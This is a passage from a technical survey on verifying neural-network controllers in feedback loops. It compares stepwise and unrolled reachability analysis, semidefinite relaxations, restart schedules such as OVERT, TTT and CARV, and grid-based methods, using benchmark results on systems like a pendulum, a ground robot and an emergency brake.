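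The test with linear programs covered 30 steps and the test with backward propagation covered three. This gap does not measure the difference between the two methods, because the second test also had a disturbance, a different initial set and different networks. Chen and colleagues do attribute part of the short horizon to backward propagation, which solves a weaker relaxation than the linear program.

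Both tests support the theorem, and the first shows that the difference can be large. Neither includes a safety property, so they do not show how often unrolling makes a failed proof succeed. The bounds also apply only to the trained networks, not to the cart.

### Keeping the better of two bounds

A verifier that has run both analyses can intersect their bounds. If one analysis proves that a variable lies in [−1.5, 0] and the other that it lies in [−1, 0.5], the variable must lie in [−1, 0]. The intersection is sound because both intervals are sound, and it is never looser than either. An empty intersection would mean that at least one of the computations contains an error.

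The verifier can intersect intervals for neurons as well as for states. CLIPPER first runs a stepwise pass. During the unrolled pass, it intersects each neuron's range with the stepwise range for the same neuron, which gives smaller triangles. It also reports the tighter of the two final bounds at each step, so the result is at least as tight as the stepwise one, even if a narrower neuron range leads to a worse choice of slope.

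Akinwande and colleagues applied this method to a benchmark from Cai and colleagues, in which an emergency braking system that reads camera images must stop a car before it reaches an obstacle. Earlier analysis had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, but 1,105 of those followed from a simple argument about how far the car can travel before it stops, which requires no analysis of the network. The tighter bounds from unrolling contributed little here, settling only nine cells, while the stepwise bounds settled 44, with some overlap between the methods.

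### Examples with one step and with several

Current tools can bound an unrolled graph, but the graphs in many published examples contain only one step. Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts any graph built from operations it supports, including sines, cosines, products and the common activation functions. Li and colleagues' reachability examples bound one step and pass the resulting box to the next. This is stepwise analysis, although they describe it as "unrolling" the process step by step.

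The stability examples don't need several steps either. To show that the system keeps approaching its resting point, it is enough to check that, in one step from any state in a region, an energy-like function of the state decreases and the state stays in the region.

The same tutorial sketches a planning problem that joins H steps. The graph takes the control actions at each step as inputs and outputs their total cost. The tool searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, rather than checking the safety of a fixed controller. The example code for planning covers only a single step.

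*BaB-ND* (2024) plans over many steps with a learned model of the plant. It reports that standard CROWN bounds become too loose over a long horizon, and that the number of neuron ranges to compute grows with the horizon. It therefore stops each backward pass before reaching the inputs and estimates the bound from there. The estimates may be wrong, so they could not support a safety proof, but this is acceptable because the planner uses them only to decide which groups of actions to examine first.

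Cai and colleagues verify camera-based controllers by bounding multi-step graphs with alpha-beta-CROWN or with nnenum, a tool that analyses ReLU networks exactly. They warn that a graph covering the whole horizon can be too complex even for the best current verifiers, and they joined at most three steps on the braking system. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) also uses alpha-beta-CROWN on blocks of several steps, and starts each new block from the output bounds of the one before.

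CLIPPER can carry linear bounds back through the whole horizon, but it uses stepwise analysis by default. When the stepwise sets fail to prove a property, it uses the unrolled graph and tightens the sets at the steps where the check failed.

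## Semidefinite relaxations over several steps

A triangle relaxation bounds each neuron's output using only that neuron's input. Semidefinite relaxations also use products of variables, such as one neuron's output times another's. Including these products can exclude combinations of neuron values that separate triangles allow, but the matrix that holds them grows with each unrolled step.

### Products of variables in a matrix

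A ReLU with input y and output z satisfies

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z(z − y) = 0.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or y, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Together they describe the ReLU exactly, without a binary variable or a range for y. But the equation is quadratic and makes the problem non-convex, so a solver cannot optimise over it efficiently.

To get around this, the verifier replaces each product by a new variable. It writes Y for y², P for yz and Z for z², and puts them in a matrix V with rows (1, y, z), (y, Y, P) and (z, P, Z). The ReLU's equation becomes Z = P, which is linear. If Y, P and Z are the products, V equals the vector (1, y, z) multiplied by its transpose. V then has rank 1 and is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀVw ≥ 0 for every vector w. The relaxation drops the rank condition, which is not convex, but still requires V to be positive semidefinite.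 The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle.

We can work out by hand what the relaxation allows. For a true ReLU, 2z − y equals the absolute value of y, so (2z − y)² = y². In a positive semidefinite matrix, the square of a quantity's value cannot exceed the entry for its square. So (2z − y)² ≤ Y, and therefore

z ≤ ½(y + √Y).

If y lies in [l, u], then (y − l)(u − y) ≥ 0, and replacing y² with the matrix entry Y gives Y ≤ (l + u)y − lu. For the pendulum neuron with range [−0.2, 0.4], this means Y ≤ 0.08 at y = 0, so z can be at most 0.141. The triangle relaxation limits z to 0.133 at the same point, so the semidefinite relaxation can be slightly looser for a single neuron. A verifier can also add the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite program.

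The advantage appears when several neurons share inputs. Suppose a and b lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute z1 = ReLU(a + b) and z2 = ReLU(a − b). The true maximum of z1 + z2 is 2. Separate triangles allow 3, because at a = 1 and b = 0 each neuron may output 1.5. Each triangle allows for a pre-activation as large as 2, but the two cannot both be that large, since

(a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2a² + 2b² ≤ 4.

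The matrix has entries for a², b² and ab, so it enforces this limit and lowers the bound on z1 + z2 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

### Reach-SDP

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, applied these constraints to neural feedback systems with linear plants. They describe their method as the first to compute reachable sets of such systems using convex optimisation. It solves a separate semidefinite program for each step.

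Reach-SDP also includes an inequality for every pair of neurons i and j,

(z_j − z_i)² ≤ (z_j − z_i)(y_j − y_i).

The inequality holds because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, and never rises faster than the input. If two neurons receive the same input, the inequality forces their outputs to be equal. Separate triangle relaxations over the range [−1, 1] would allow one neuron to output 0 and the other 0.5 when both inputs are 0.

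Hu and colleagues solve the problem in its dual form, where the solver looks for weights that turn the constraints into a proof. For a neuron with y between −1 and 1, a proof that z ≤ 1 is the identity

1 − z = ½(1 − y²) + ½(y − z)² + ½(z − 1)² − z(z − y).

The first term on the right is non-negative because of the range constraint, the next two are squares, and the last is zero for a ReLU. The solver looks for weights on the range and ReLU constraints that make the remainder a sum of squares, which again amounts to requiring that a matrix be semidefinite.

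The matrix for one step has one row for each state variable, one for each neuron, two for each control input, and one for the constant 1. Each control input needs two rows because a pair of ReLU layers clips it to the actuator's limits. In the first experiment, the plant was a double integrator, whose state is a position and a velocity and whose control input is an acceleration. The controller had 15 neurons, so the matrix had 20 rows. The second experiment used a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with 64 neurons, which required 77 rows. The quadrotor model is linear only because Hu and colleagues treated the tangents of pitch and roll as control inputs. They proved reach and avoid properties over six steps for the double integrator and ten for the quadrotor.

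Reach-SDP can return polytopes or ellipsoids. For a polytope, the user must choose the directions of the faces in advance, which is difficult with many state variables. Hu and colleagues recommend ellipsoids for such systems because the solver can choose their shape and orientation.

### The comparison with a partitioned linear method

A year later, Everett and colleagues compared Reach-SDP with Reach-LP, their own method based on CROWN's linear bounds. They used the double integrator with a new controller with two layers of five neurons. They ran each method with and without partitioning, and all four versions were stepwise. The partitioned versions divided the initial set into 16 cells, computed a separate sequence of sets from each cell and took the union at every step.

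| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.6 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 670 s | 12 |

The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1. Everett and colleagues report that Reach-LP with 16 cells produces sets five times tighter than Reach-SDP without partitioning, in 150 times less time.

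Partitioning accounts for the gain in tightness. Without it, Reach-LP's error was nearly eight times that of Reach-SDP. Partitioning into 16 cells cut Reach-LP's error by a factor of 47 and Reach-SDP's by a factor of 17, and made each method take about 16 times as long. Smaller cells give narrower neuron ranges, which tighten the relaxations. With both methods partitioned, Reach-LP's error was still almost three times that of Reach-SDP, but Reach-SDP took about 2,500 times as long.

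So the result suggests that computation is better used on cells than on a tighter relaxation, at least for a system with two state variables. A grid with four intervals per variable has 16 cells in two dimensions but 4,096 in six. Depth also affects the running time. On a controller with ten layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP took less than one.

Errors still accumulated from step to step in every version. Everett and colleagues suggest computing the set for a later step directly instead of through the sets in between.

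### One matrix for several steps

In an unrolled semidefinite program, the matrix contains the variables of all the joined steps, so it also has entries for products of neurons from different steps.

In the two-state example, the linear relaxation with stepwise ranges gave a lower bound of −1.5 on x1(4), because its triangle allowed x2(3) to reach 0.5. The input of that ReLU is x1(2), whose two terms cancel in the joined equations. The matrix entry for its square is therefore 0, so the formula above gives x2(3) = 0. The semidefinite relaxation thus gives the exact bound of −1 on x1(4) without recomputing any range. At step 5 its bound is also −1, compared with −1.83 for the linear relaxation.

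However, joining steps does not always tighten a semidefinite relaxation. The products link variables from different steps, so the proof by Chen and colleagues that unrolling never loosens separable methods does not carry over. In the earlier system with p(t+1) = ReLU(p(t)), q(t+1) = ReLU(p(t)) − p(t) and p(0) between −1 and 1, q(2) is always 0. If a verifier encodes every ReLU by its quadratic constraints alone, a stepwise analysis first finds that p(1) lies in [0, 1], which implies p(1)² ≤ p(1), and then proves q(2) ≤ 0.125. The joined program lacks this inequality. It allows p(1) to be 0 while the entry for its square is 1, so its upper bound on q(2) is 0.5.

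Adding the stepwise ranges to the joined program ensures that its bounds are no looser than the stepwise bounds, because every solution of the joined program then also satisfies the constraints of each stepwise program.

The same matrix can represent a plant with polynomial dynamics, because its entries already include products of state variables. For higher powers, Everett and colleagues introduce extra variables, such as s = x², which turns x³ into the product of s and x. They tried this on an oscillator with a cubic term, one step at a time for six steps, and describe the bounds as relatively loose. A sine still needs separate bounds because it is not a polynomial.

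The cost of joining comes from the size of the matrix. With n state variables, m neurons and other nonlinear terms per step, and k steps, the matrix has

1 + n(k + 1) + mk

rows. The pendulum has n = 2 and m = 51, for 50 neurons and one sine. One step needs 56 rows and 25 steps need 1,328. The matrix is symmetric, so the number of distinct entries rises from 1,596 to 882,456. Solving time usually grows at least with the cube of the number of rows, according to Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*. Doubling a long horizon would then take at least about eight times as long.

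### Splitting the matrix along the chain

Most of these entries are products that no constraint uses. For example, the neurons at step 3 and those at step 8 never appear in the same equation, because step 3 affects step 8 only through the states in between. The verifier can therefore replace the large matrix with one small matrix for each step. For the pendulum, each small matrix contains the state before the step, the neurons and the sine, the state after the step, and the constant 1. Matrices for consecutive steps must agree on the entries they share, which are θ and ω between the two steps, their squares and their product. The 25 matrices have 56 rows each and about 40,000 distinct entries in total.

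An example with three variables a, b and c, whose squares are all 1, shows why this can be exact. Suppose one small matrix gives ab = 0.8 and the next gives bc = 0.6. The product ac appears in neither, but setting it to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 makes the full matrix positive semidefinite. For a chain, such missing entries can always be filled in.

The general condition uses a graph with a vertex for every variable and an edge between any two variables that share a small matrix. If this graph is chordal, the split program has the same optimum as the large one, and so the same relaxation error. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge connecting two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle.

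A cycle without such an edge can loosen the relaxation. Suppose a² = b² = c² = d² = 1, with ab = bc = cd = 1 and da = −1. Each two-variable matrix is positive semidefinite, but no full matrix with these entries is, because the first three products force all four variables to be equal, which would make da equal to 1. A property that compares the last state with the first, such as "the pendulum ends closer to upright than it started", creates such a cycle. Xue and colleagues remove the cycle by including the network's last hidden layer in every small matrix.

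Reach-SDP's pair inequalities also create links if they cover neurons at different steps. A verifier can keep the inequalities within a layer, but it must either drop those between distant steps or use larger matrices. Xue and colleagues omit the pair terms, citing a counterexample to their use in a more general class of constraints. The inequality is still sound for two ReLUs in the same network, for the reason given above.

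### Sparse methods and their tests

Work on sparsity began with single networks, whose layers form a chain just as time steps do. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou used sparsity to make DeepSDP, the single-network method on which Reach-SDP builds, much faster with no loss of accuracy. Xue and colleagues point out that this use of sparsity could not handle properties that relate a network's output to its input. They removed this restriction and proved that the resulting split is exact.

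Xue and colleagues also tested joined steps, using a ReLU network trained to predict the next state of a cart with a pole, with no separate controller. They composed the network with itself up to 30 times. Each copy had four hidden layers of 40 neurons. With three copies, DeepSDP's matrix had 484 rows, not counting the row for the constant, and DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on a machine with 692 gigabytes. The split version mostly uses matrices of 121 rows, regardless of the number of steps.

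A second split divides most of these into matrices of 81 and 41 rows by forcing some entries to be zero. Any bound it gives is valid, because every solution of the split version also solves the first version. Xue and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy in their experiments, but they only conjecture that this always holds.

The speed-up depends partly on the form in which the problem is given to the solver. When Xue and colleagues rewrote the original DeepSDP program in its dual form before solving it, it often ran more than ten times as fast. On the larger network, it was then more than three times as fast as the version with only the first split. The doubly split version was still the fastest on long horizons. Neither split helps with very wide layers, because each small matrix must cover at least two adjacent layers.

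These runs show that a solver can handle 30 joined steps, but they provide little evidence about tightness. Xue and colleagues plotted boxes for only the first eight steps and did not compare them with stepwise ones. The runs also needed preliminary ranges, which came from bound propagation. In a separate test on bounding the ratio of the output's size to the input's, the ReLU constraints were too weak to give any bound without ranges.

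Two more recent semidefinite papers address a different problem, stability. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) cites Reach-SDP as earlier work on reachable sets. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) uses semidefinite programs to search for a Lyapunov function, a decreasing, energy-like function used to prove stability. Such a function does not give a box containing the pendulum's state at step 25.

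## Restarting the unrolled computation at intervals

To bound the pendulum at each of 25 steps without restarting, a verifier solves a query with one copy of the loop, then one with two copies, and so on up to 25, for a total of 325 copies. Stepwise analysis needs only 25 copies, but its boxes are too loose to prove the property. A compromise is to join a few steps, compute an explicit set from them, and start a new unrolled computation from that set, though it is difficult to decide where to restart.

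### OVERT's hybrid scheme

Sidrane and colleagues call their version "hybrid-symbolic". The user supplies a list of block lengths. With the list [5, 10, 5], for example, OVERT restarts after steps 5 and 15 and finishes at step 20.

During the run, OVERT tracks two boxes, the current box and the box from which the current block of n steps started. Both begin as the initial set.

1. OVERT computes its piecewise-linear bounds on the plant over the current box and stores them.
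2. It computes the next box from the current one, using a single copy of the loop. This becomes the current box.
3. It repeats both operations until it has boxes for the first n − 1 steps of the block.
4. It bounds the plant once more, over the box for step n − 1.
5. It joins all n stored relaxations in one unrolled query that begins at the block's starting box, and minimises and maximises each state variable at step n.
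6. The resulting box becomes both the current box and the starting box of the next block.

The next block must use only its own relaxations, although the published pseudocode never empties the list.

For the pendulum, the list is [10, 10, 5]. The boxes for steps 1 to 9 come from one-step computations, and the box for step 10 comes from ten joined copies that start at the initial set. The proof here also depends on the one-step boxes, because the angle must stay above its limit at every step, not just at steps 10, 20 and 25. The restart makes the boxes for steps 11 to 19 tighter, because they are computed from the tight box at step 10.

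The whole run consists of 22 one-step queries, two ten-step queries and one five-step query. Together they contain 47 copies of the loop, and the longest query has 500 ReLUs.

Restarts can also shorten feasibility queries. Sidrane and colleagues outline a procedure that, at each step, runs a query from the latest restart to check whether the property can fail. When the query becomes long enough, the procedure computes a new starting box. They did not need the procedure because their full-length queries were already fast, but they expect it to be even faster. However, a violation found after a restart may begin at a state the system never reaches, as with any query that starts from a computed box.

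*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* applies the same scheme backward from a target set, computing an unrolled set after every third one-step set.

### What a restart can lose

A restart discards the relations between state variables, so the precision lost depends on how well a box fits the true set at that step. In the two-state example, the true states at step 2 are (0, a) with a between 0 and 1. This line segment is parallel to an axis, so it is already a box, and a restart there loses no precision. A restart after step 1 replaces the diagonal of true states with the whole square, which widens the range of x1 at step 2 from the value 0 to [−1, 1].

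The table gives the range of x1 for several restart schedules. The verifier treats ReLUs exactly and computes every set by unrolling from the latest restart.

| Restart after | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | [−1, 1] | [−2, 1] | [−3, 1] | [−4, 1] |
| Steps 1 and 3 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] |
| Steps 2 and 4 | 0 | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] |
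| No step | 0 | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] |

The two middle schedules restart equally often, but only the one that restarts after steps 2 and 4 is exact. It proves that x1 stays above −1.5 for four steps, while the one that restarts after steps 1 and 3 fails to prove this bound at step 4.

The range of x1 at step 3 is correct even with a restart after step 1. From a state (p, q) in the box at step 1, x1 becomes p − q at step 2 and −q at step 3, because p cancels. The joined equations keep this cancellation, so the extra states in the square do not affect the range of x1 at step 3. They do widen the range of x2 at step 3, which is [0, 1] instead of 0, and the restart after step 3 carries this error into x1 at step 4.

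A restart can even tighten the result when the verifier relaxes the ReLUs and takes its preliminary ranges from one-step boxes. In the earlier calculation, which used this method without a restart, the lower bound on x1 at step 4 was −1.5. Unrolling the first two steps shows that x1 is exactly 0 at step 2. If the verifier restarts from that result, it doesn't need a triangle relaxation for the next ReLU, and the lower bound at step 4 is −1, the true value.

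OVERT's bounds on the plant have the same kind of dependence. Without a restart, the sine bounds for the pendulum's last step rely on a box produced by 24 successive one-step computations. The list [10, 10, 5] reduces this to four, starting from a tight box.

### The experiments of 2021

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV, which carries sets called stars through the network and the plant one step at a time. They had added discrete-time support to NNV themselves, and neither tool split the initial set.

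| System | Steps | Unrolled queries at steps | OVERT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | 99 s, proved | 483 s, not proved |
| TORA | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | 232 s, proved | no result within 12 hours |

NNV's sets for the pendulum grew to widths of around a million by the last five steps, then stopped containing the true states, which were still near the origin. At steps 24 and 25 the sets collapsed to lines. Sidrane and colleagues suspect numerical errors. The sets would be unreliable even if they had avoided the unsafe region. NNV was also running outside the setting it was built for, so the comparison may be a poor guide to its performance on continuous-time plants.

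The effect of the restart schedule is clearer from running OVERT with and without unrolled queries than from comparing it with NNV, because the two tools also differ in how they treat the network and the sine. On the pendulum with the larger controller, which has two layers of 50 neurons, stepwise analysis took less than four minutes and could not prove the property. The hybrid scheme, which includes unrolled queries, proved it in just under twelve minutes, about three times as long.

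Other systems gained less. For TORA and the car, Sidrane and colleagues restarted every five steps to keep the queries solvable, and the hybrid sets differed less from the stepwise sets than they did for the pendulum. For the cruise control system, they used unrolled queries at steps 20, 40 and 55, but the bounds on the distance between the two cars were only modestly tighter. They attribute this to the system. A long block helps only if the stepwise boxes discard relations that affect later steps.

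These schedules were all chosen by hand, so a user with a new system would have to find by trial how many steps a solver can join and which restart points work.

### A schedule chosen from a time budget

Sidrane and Tumova's algorithm, TTT, automatically chooses how many steps to join based on a time budget that the user gives in seconds. It uses OVERT to compute the sets.

TTT begins with a search phase that solves an unrolled query over one step, then two, then three, always starting from the initial set. The boxes it finds in this phase involve no restart, so they are tight. Sidrane and Tumova want tight boxes early in the run because small errors there grow over later steps.

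After each query, TTT divides the solving time by the number of joined steps and keeps the largest value so far as its estimate of the time per step, e. If the last query joined m steps of a horizon of n, one more search query would take about (m + 1)e seconds, and covering the rest of the horizon would then take about (n − m − 1)e. The total is ne for any m, and the search continues as long as ne is less than the time left in the budget.

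In a hypothetical run over 25 steps with a budget of 300 seconds, the first seven queries take 100 seconds in total. The seventh, which covers seven steps, takes 35 seconds, or 5 per step. The estimate for finishing is therefore 25 × 5 = 125 seconds, and 200 seconds remain, so TTT runs an eight-step query. That query takes 80 seconds, or 10 per step. The estimate rises to 250 seconds, but only 120 remain, so the search ends.

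In the jump phase, TTT restarts from the last box it found and covers the remaining steps in blocks. In this run, 17 steps remain, so TTT works out that it needs three blocks and makes them as equal as possible, at six, six and five steps. Blocks of eight would leave a single step for the final block, which would make the final set loose. The restarts fall at steps 8, 14 and 20. If a six-step query takes 24 seconds, as it might have during the search, the three blocks fit easily into the remaining time.

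The estimate assumes that a step takes equally long in short and long queries. Sidrane and Tumova acknowledge that this is only roughly true, since query time can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case and also depends on the starting set. To limit overruns, they set a time limit for each query. If the solver reaches the limit during the search, TTT moves to the jump phase and plans with blocks at least one step shorter than the query that stopped. If the solver reaches it during the jump phase, TTT shortens the blocks by one step. Stopping early is safe because OVERT uses the dual bound, but TTT lets the solver continue until it has a finite solution with a relative gap below 50%, so a run can still exceed its budget.

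TTT was tested on four of OVERT's benchmarks. The error measure was the total volume of the computed boxes over all steps, divided by the total volume of the smallest boxes around a million simulated trajectories. A value of 1 would mean the computed boxes fit the simulated states exactly. The results for the two car controllers, which have 100 and 200 neurons, were as follows:

| Car controller | Measure | One step at a time | Hand-tuned | TTT |
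|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | Volume error | 37.7 | 4.90 | 3.89 |
| 100 neurons | Time | 10.3 s | 400 s | 117 s |
| 200 neurons | Volume error | 37.9 | 5.29 | 4.43 |
| 200 neurons | Time | 11.1 s | 378 s | 131 s |

For both controllers, TTT gave a smaller error than the hand-tuned schedule in about a third of the time. Volume exaggerates the differences somewhat, because it multiplies the excess widths of four state variables. Measured by the sum of the boxes' half-widths, the errors for the smaller controller were 1.88, 1.31 and 1.28. By that measure, TTT and the hand-tuned schedule are almost equally tight, and TTT's advantage is mainly speed.

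The gains were smaller on the other two systems. TTT was 21% faster than the hand-tuned schedule on the pendulum, with less error, and 24% faster on TORA with about the same error. When Sidrane and Tumova gave TTT more time on the pendulum than the hand-tuned schedule had taken, its error was 40% lower.

These figures make TTT look slightly better than it would in practice, because Sidrane and Tumova ran it with many budgets and then selected runs that matched or beat the hand-tuned schedule. A user has to choose a budget before seeing any result. However, the times for the hand-tuned schedule leave out the earlier runs used to tune it.

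With an unlimited budget, TTT would stay in the search phase to the end and compute every set directly from the initial set. For a separable method, these are the tightest sets possible with given relaxations. But a larger finite budget does not always give tighter sets than a smaller one. If the search in the example above had reached nine steps instead of eight, the remaining 16 steps would form two blocks of eight, with restarts at steps 9 and 17. The set at step 20 would then be an intermediate set, three steps after a restart, whereas with the smaller budget TTT computes it by joining six steps from step 14. A larger budget can also move a restart to a step where a box fits the true set badly, like step 1 in the two-state example. Sidrane and Tumova similarly note that a short query can beat a long one if it starts from a tighter set. The errors they measured generally fell as the budget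 rose, but not at every increase.

### Refining only the boxes that touch the unsafe set

TTT tightens sets regardless of the property being verified. Much of this tightening may be unnecessary for a safety proof, since a loose box is sufficient if it contains no unsafe states. Rober and How's algorithm, CARV, uses this observation. It computes one-step boxes and checks each against the safety constraints. If a box passes, CARV moves on to the next step.

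If the box at step t fails, CARV recomputes it from an earlier set by joining copies of the loop, up to a limit of k steps that the user sets. It works backwards from step t − 2, using only sets that it has already refined by unrolling, until a box passes. It tries the nearest refined set first because that query is the shortest.

If CARV goes back k steps without success, it rebuilds the sequence of sets that leads to step t. Suppose the box at step 35 fails the check, no earlier set has been refined, and k is 10. CARV goes back ten steps at a time, to 25, 15 and 5, and then to the initial set. It then works forwards, computing the set at step 5 from the initial set, the set at step 15 from the one at step 5, and so on up to step 35. The boxes at the steps in between stay unchanged because they have already passed the check. The next one-step box is computed from the refined set at step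 35.

If the refined box still contains unsafe states, CARV stops without a proof.

Rober and How compared CARV with three other methods, and all four used CROWN to compute bounds. Partitioning split the initial set into cells and bounded each cell one step at a time. Full unrolling never restarted. The hybrid method restarted at fixed intervals, as OVERT does, but used CROWN's linear bounds instead of a mixed-integer program.

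One test system was a double integrator over 30 steps, with limits on its position and velocity. The other was a ground robot that drives at constant speed while a network with 70 hidden neurons steers it past two round obstacles. Its state was two coordinates and a heading, and the horizon was 52 steps of 0.2 seconds each.

| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | 20.8 s | 540 s |
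| Full unrolling | 29.4 s | out of memory |
| Hybrid, fixed intervals | 1.8 s, not proved | 9.7 s, not proved |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

For the ground robot, partitioning needed a grid of 6 × 6 × 18 cells, which required 33,696 one-step computations over the horizon and used all 32 gigabytes of memory. Rober and How found this grid by trial and error. Full unrolling ran out of memory after computing 40 sets in 390 seconds, and they estimate that the whole horizon would have taken 864 seconds. The hybrid method with a restart every ten steps produced two boxes near the end that overlapped an obstacle. CARV with the same limit of ten computed only one-step boxes until about step 35, where one touched the second obstacle. It then refined backwards as described above.

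The hybrid method might have succeeded with a better interval, so Rober and How varied it from 6 to 24 steps. Neither the hybrid method nor CARV proved safety at 6 or 7 steps, and both did at 8. At every larger value they tested, only CARV did. The hybrid method probably fails at these longer intervals because it fills the gaps between unrolled sets with one-step boxes, which must also avoid the obstacles and have longer to grow when the gaps are wider. CARV refines any box that fails the safety check, so where it restarts matters less. Rober and How observed that every limit above the smallest successful one also worked for CARV, but they leave a proof of this to future work.

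They then enlarged both obstacles, whose radii are 2.2 and 1.6, to see how large an increase each method could handle. The hybrid method, run with an interval of 8, the only one that had succeeded, failed when the radii grew by only 0.002. Partitioning still worked with an increase of 0.11. CARV worked up to an increase of 0.20 with a limit of ten steps and 0.29 with a limit of 24. No method that encloses the robot's states in boxes can go beyond 0.33 here.

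CARV's short running time depends on the property being verified. The ground robot passes close to the obstacles during only part of its route, so most of the loose boxes need no refinement. CARV would have to refine far more often for a system that always runs close to its limits. An engineer who adds a constraint must also recheck the existing boxes, some of which may now need refinement. CARV also leaves the choice of k to the user, although Rober and How suggest that TTT's time budget could be used to set it. Their two test systems have only two and three state variables, so the tests do not show how CARV performs on larger systems.

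### Restarting from grid cells

All of these methods restart from a single box, whereas Cai and colleagues use a collection of small boxes, the cells of a fixed grid over the state space. The cells can follow a diagonal or curved set more closely than one box can, but the verifier has to analyse each cell separately. With camera-based controllers, each analysis includes an image generator as well as the controller.

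The method unrolls the loop in blocks of m steps, where m is an input. It starts with the cells that overlap the initial set. It computes the reachable set from these cells after one step with one copy of the loop, after two steps with two copies, and so on up to m, and marks all cells that each set overlaps. The cells marked for step m become the start of the next block. OVERT fills the gaps in a block with one-step boxes, but this method computes the set at every step directly from the start of the block.

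The run ends at the horizon, or earlier if the cells at the end of a block are the same as those at its start. In that case every later block would give the same cells, so the marked cells contain all future states. A method with restarts can therefore sometimes prove safety for unlimited time, even though each query covers only a few steps.

In the taxiing test, an aircraft rolls along a taxiway at 5 metres per second and a controller corrects its steering once a second. The state consists of the sideways distance from the centre line and the heading error, and the grid has 128 × 128 cells. Earlier work had bounded the steering angle separately from the aircraft's motion. Cai and colleagues compared that approach with their own method for m = 1, which analyses steering and motion together but restarts at every step, and for m = 2.

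| Method | Cells at step 2, from one cell | Cells after convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 55 | 661 |
| m = 1 | 40 | 383 |
| m = 2 | 25 | 240 |

The row for m = 1 shows the effect of each change separately. Analysing the steering and the motion together reduced the final set by 42%, and joining two steps reduced it by another 37%.

The smaller sets made a difference on harder problems. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the earlier method and the version with m = 1 could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the version with m = 2 could. With a less well-trained controller, both new versions succeeded where the earlier method failed.

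The second test system is the emergency brake that Akinwande and colleagues later analysed with CLIPPER. The grid of 100 × 100 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, so each cell spans 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. Cai and colleagues used a backward search to find the cells from which the car is certain to stop in time.

The search collects all cells that might lead to a collision. It starts with the unsafe cells and those from which the car might reach an unsafe cell in fewer than m steps. It then adds every cell from which the car might reach a collected cell in exactly m steps, and repeats this until it finds no more. Suppose m is 3 and a car collides after eight steps. The cell it occupies after six steps is collected at the start, because it is two steps from the collision. The search then adds the cell the car occupies after three steps,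 and then the cell where the car began. Any cell outside the final collection is safe. The verifier computes the successors of each cell and reads the resulting table in reverse, so it never has to run the network backwards.

With m = 1 and a controller that acts 20 times a second, the method could not prove a single cell safe, not even for a car almost 60 metres away that was barely moving. At 0.3 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds. If it starts close enough to the next cell, it crosses the boundary, and the method marks that whole cell as reachable. The method also rounds the speed back up to the top of its cell, which discards any slowing from the brakes. Because this can happen at every step, the car in the analysis can cover 60 metres in about five seconds, while a real car at that speed would take more than three minutes.

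Joining two or three steps gives the car more time to slow down before the method rounds the car's state to whole cells. Having the controller act less often has a similar effect, so Cai and colleagues also tried controllers that act ten and five times a second.

| Actions per second | Cells unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, m = 1 | Proved safe, m = 2 | Proved safe, m = 3 | Undecided with m = 3 |
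|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The number of cells proved safe follows the time between restarts more closely than the number of joined steps. Two steps of 0.05 seconds give 384 safe cells, and one step of 0.1 seconds gives 390. Two steps of 0.1 seconds give 2,892, and one step of 0.2 seconds gives 2,859. Slowing the controller therefore makes verification easier without enlarging the query, but it also changes the system. The number of cells with a simulated collision rose by 4.4% when the controller was slowed from 20 actions a second to five.

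These figures are for a convolutional controller. A larger version with a transformer, acting ten times a second, gave almost the same results, with 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells proved safe and 7.8% undecided.

Cai and colleagues report total running times, summed over all their machines, of 51 hours for the taxiing grid with m = 1 and 3,955 hours with m = 2. The increase was smaller for the braking system, where the convolutional version took 125 hours with m = 1 and 374 with m = 3, and the transformer version took 2,631 and 3,609. This may be partly because the taxiing analysis computed exact sets for a ReLU network, whereas the braking analysis used alpha-beta-CROWN to prove limits on the output. The machines also differed, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

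Both systems have two state variables. With four, a grid as fine as the one for the braking system would have 100 million cells.

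## Branch and bound on the unrolled graph

Linear bounds on an unrolled graph can be too loose to prove a property that holds. Branch and bound tightens them by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier bounds each case, discards the cases it can prove, and splits the others again. It stops when no cases are left, which proves the property, or when it finds a real violation.

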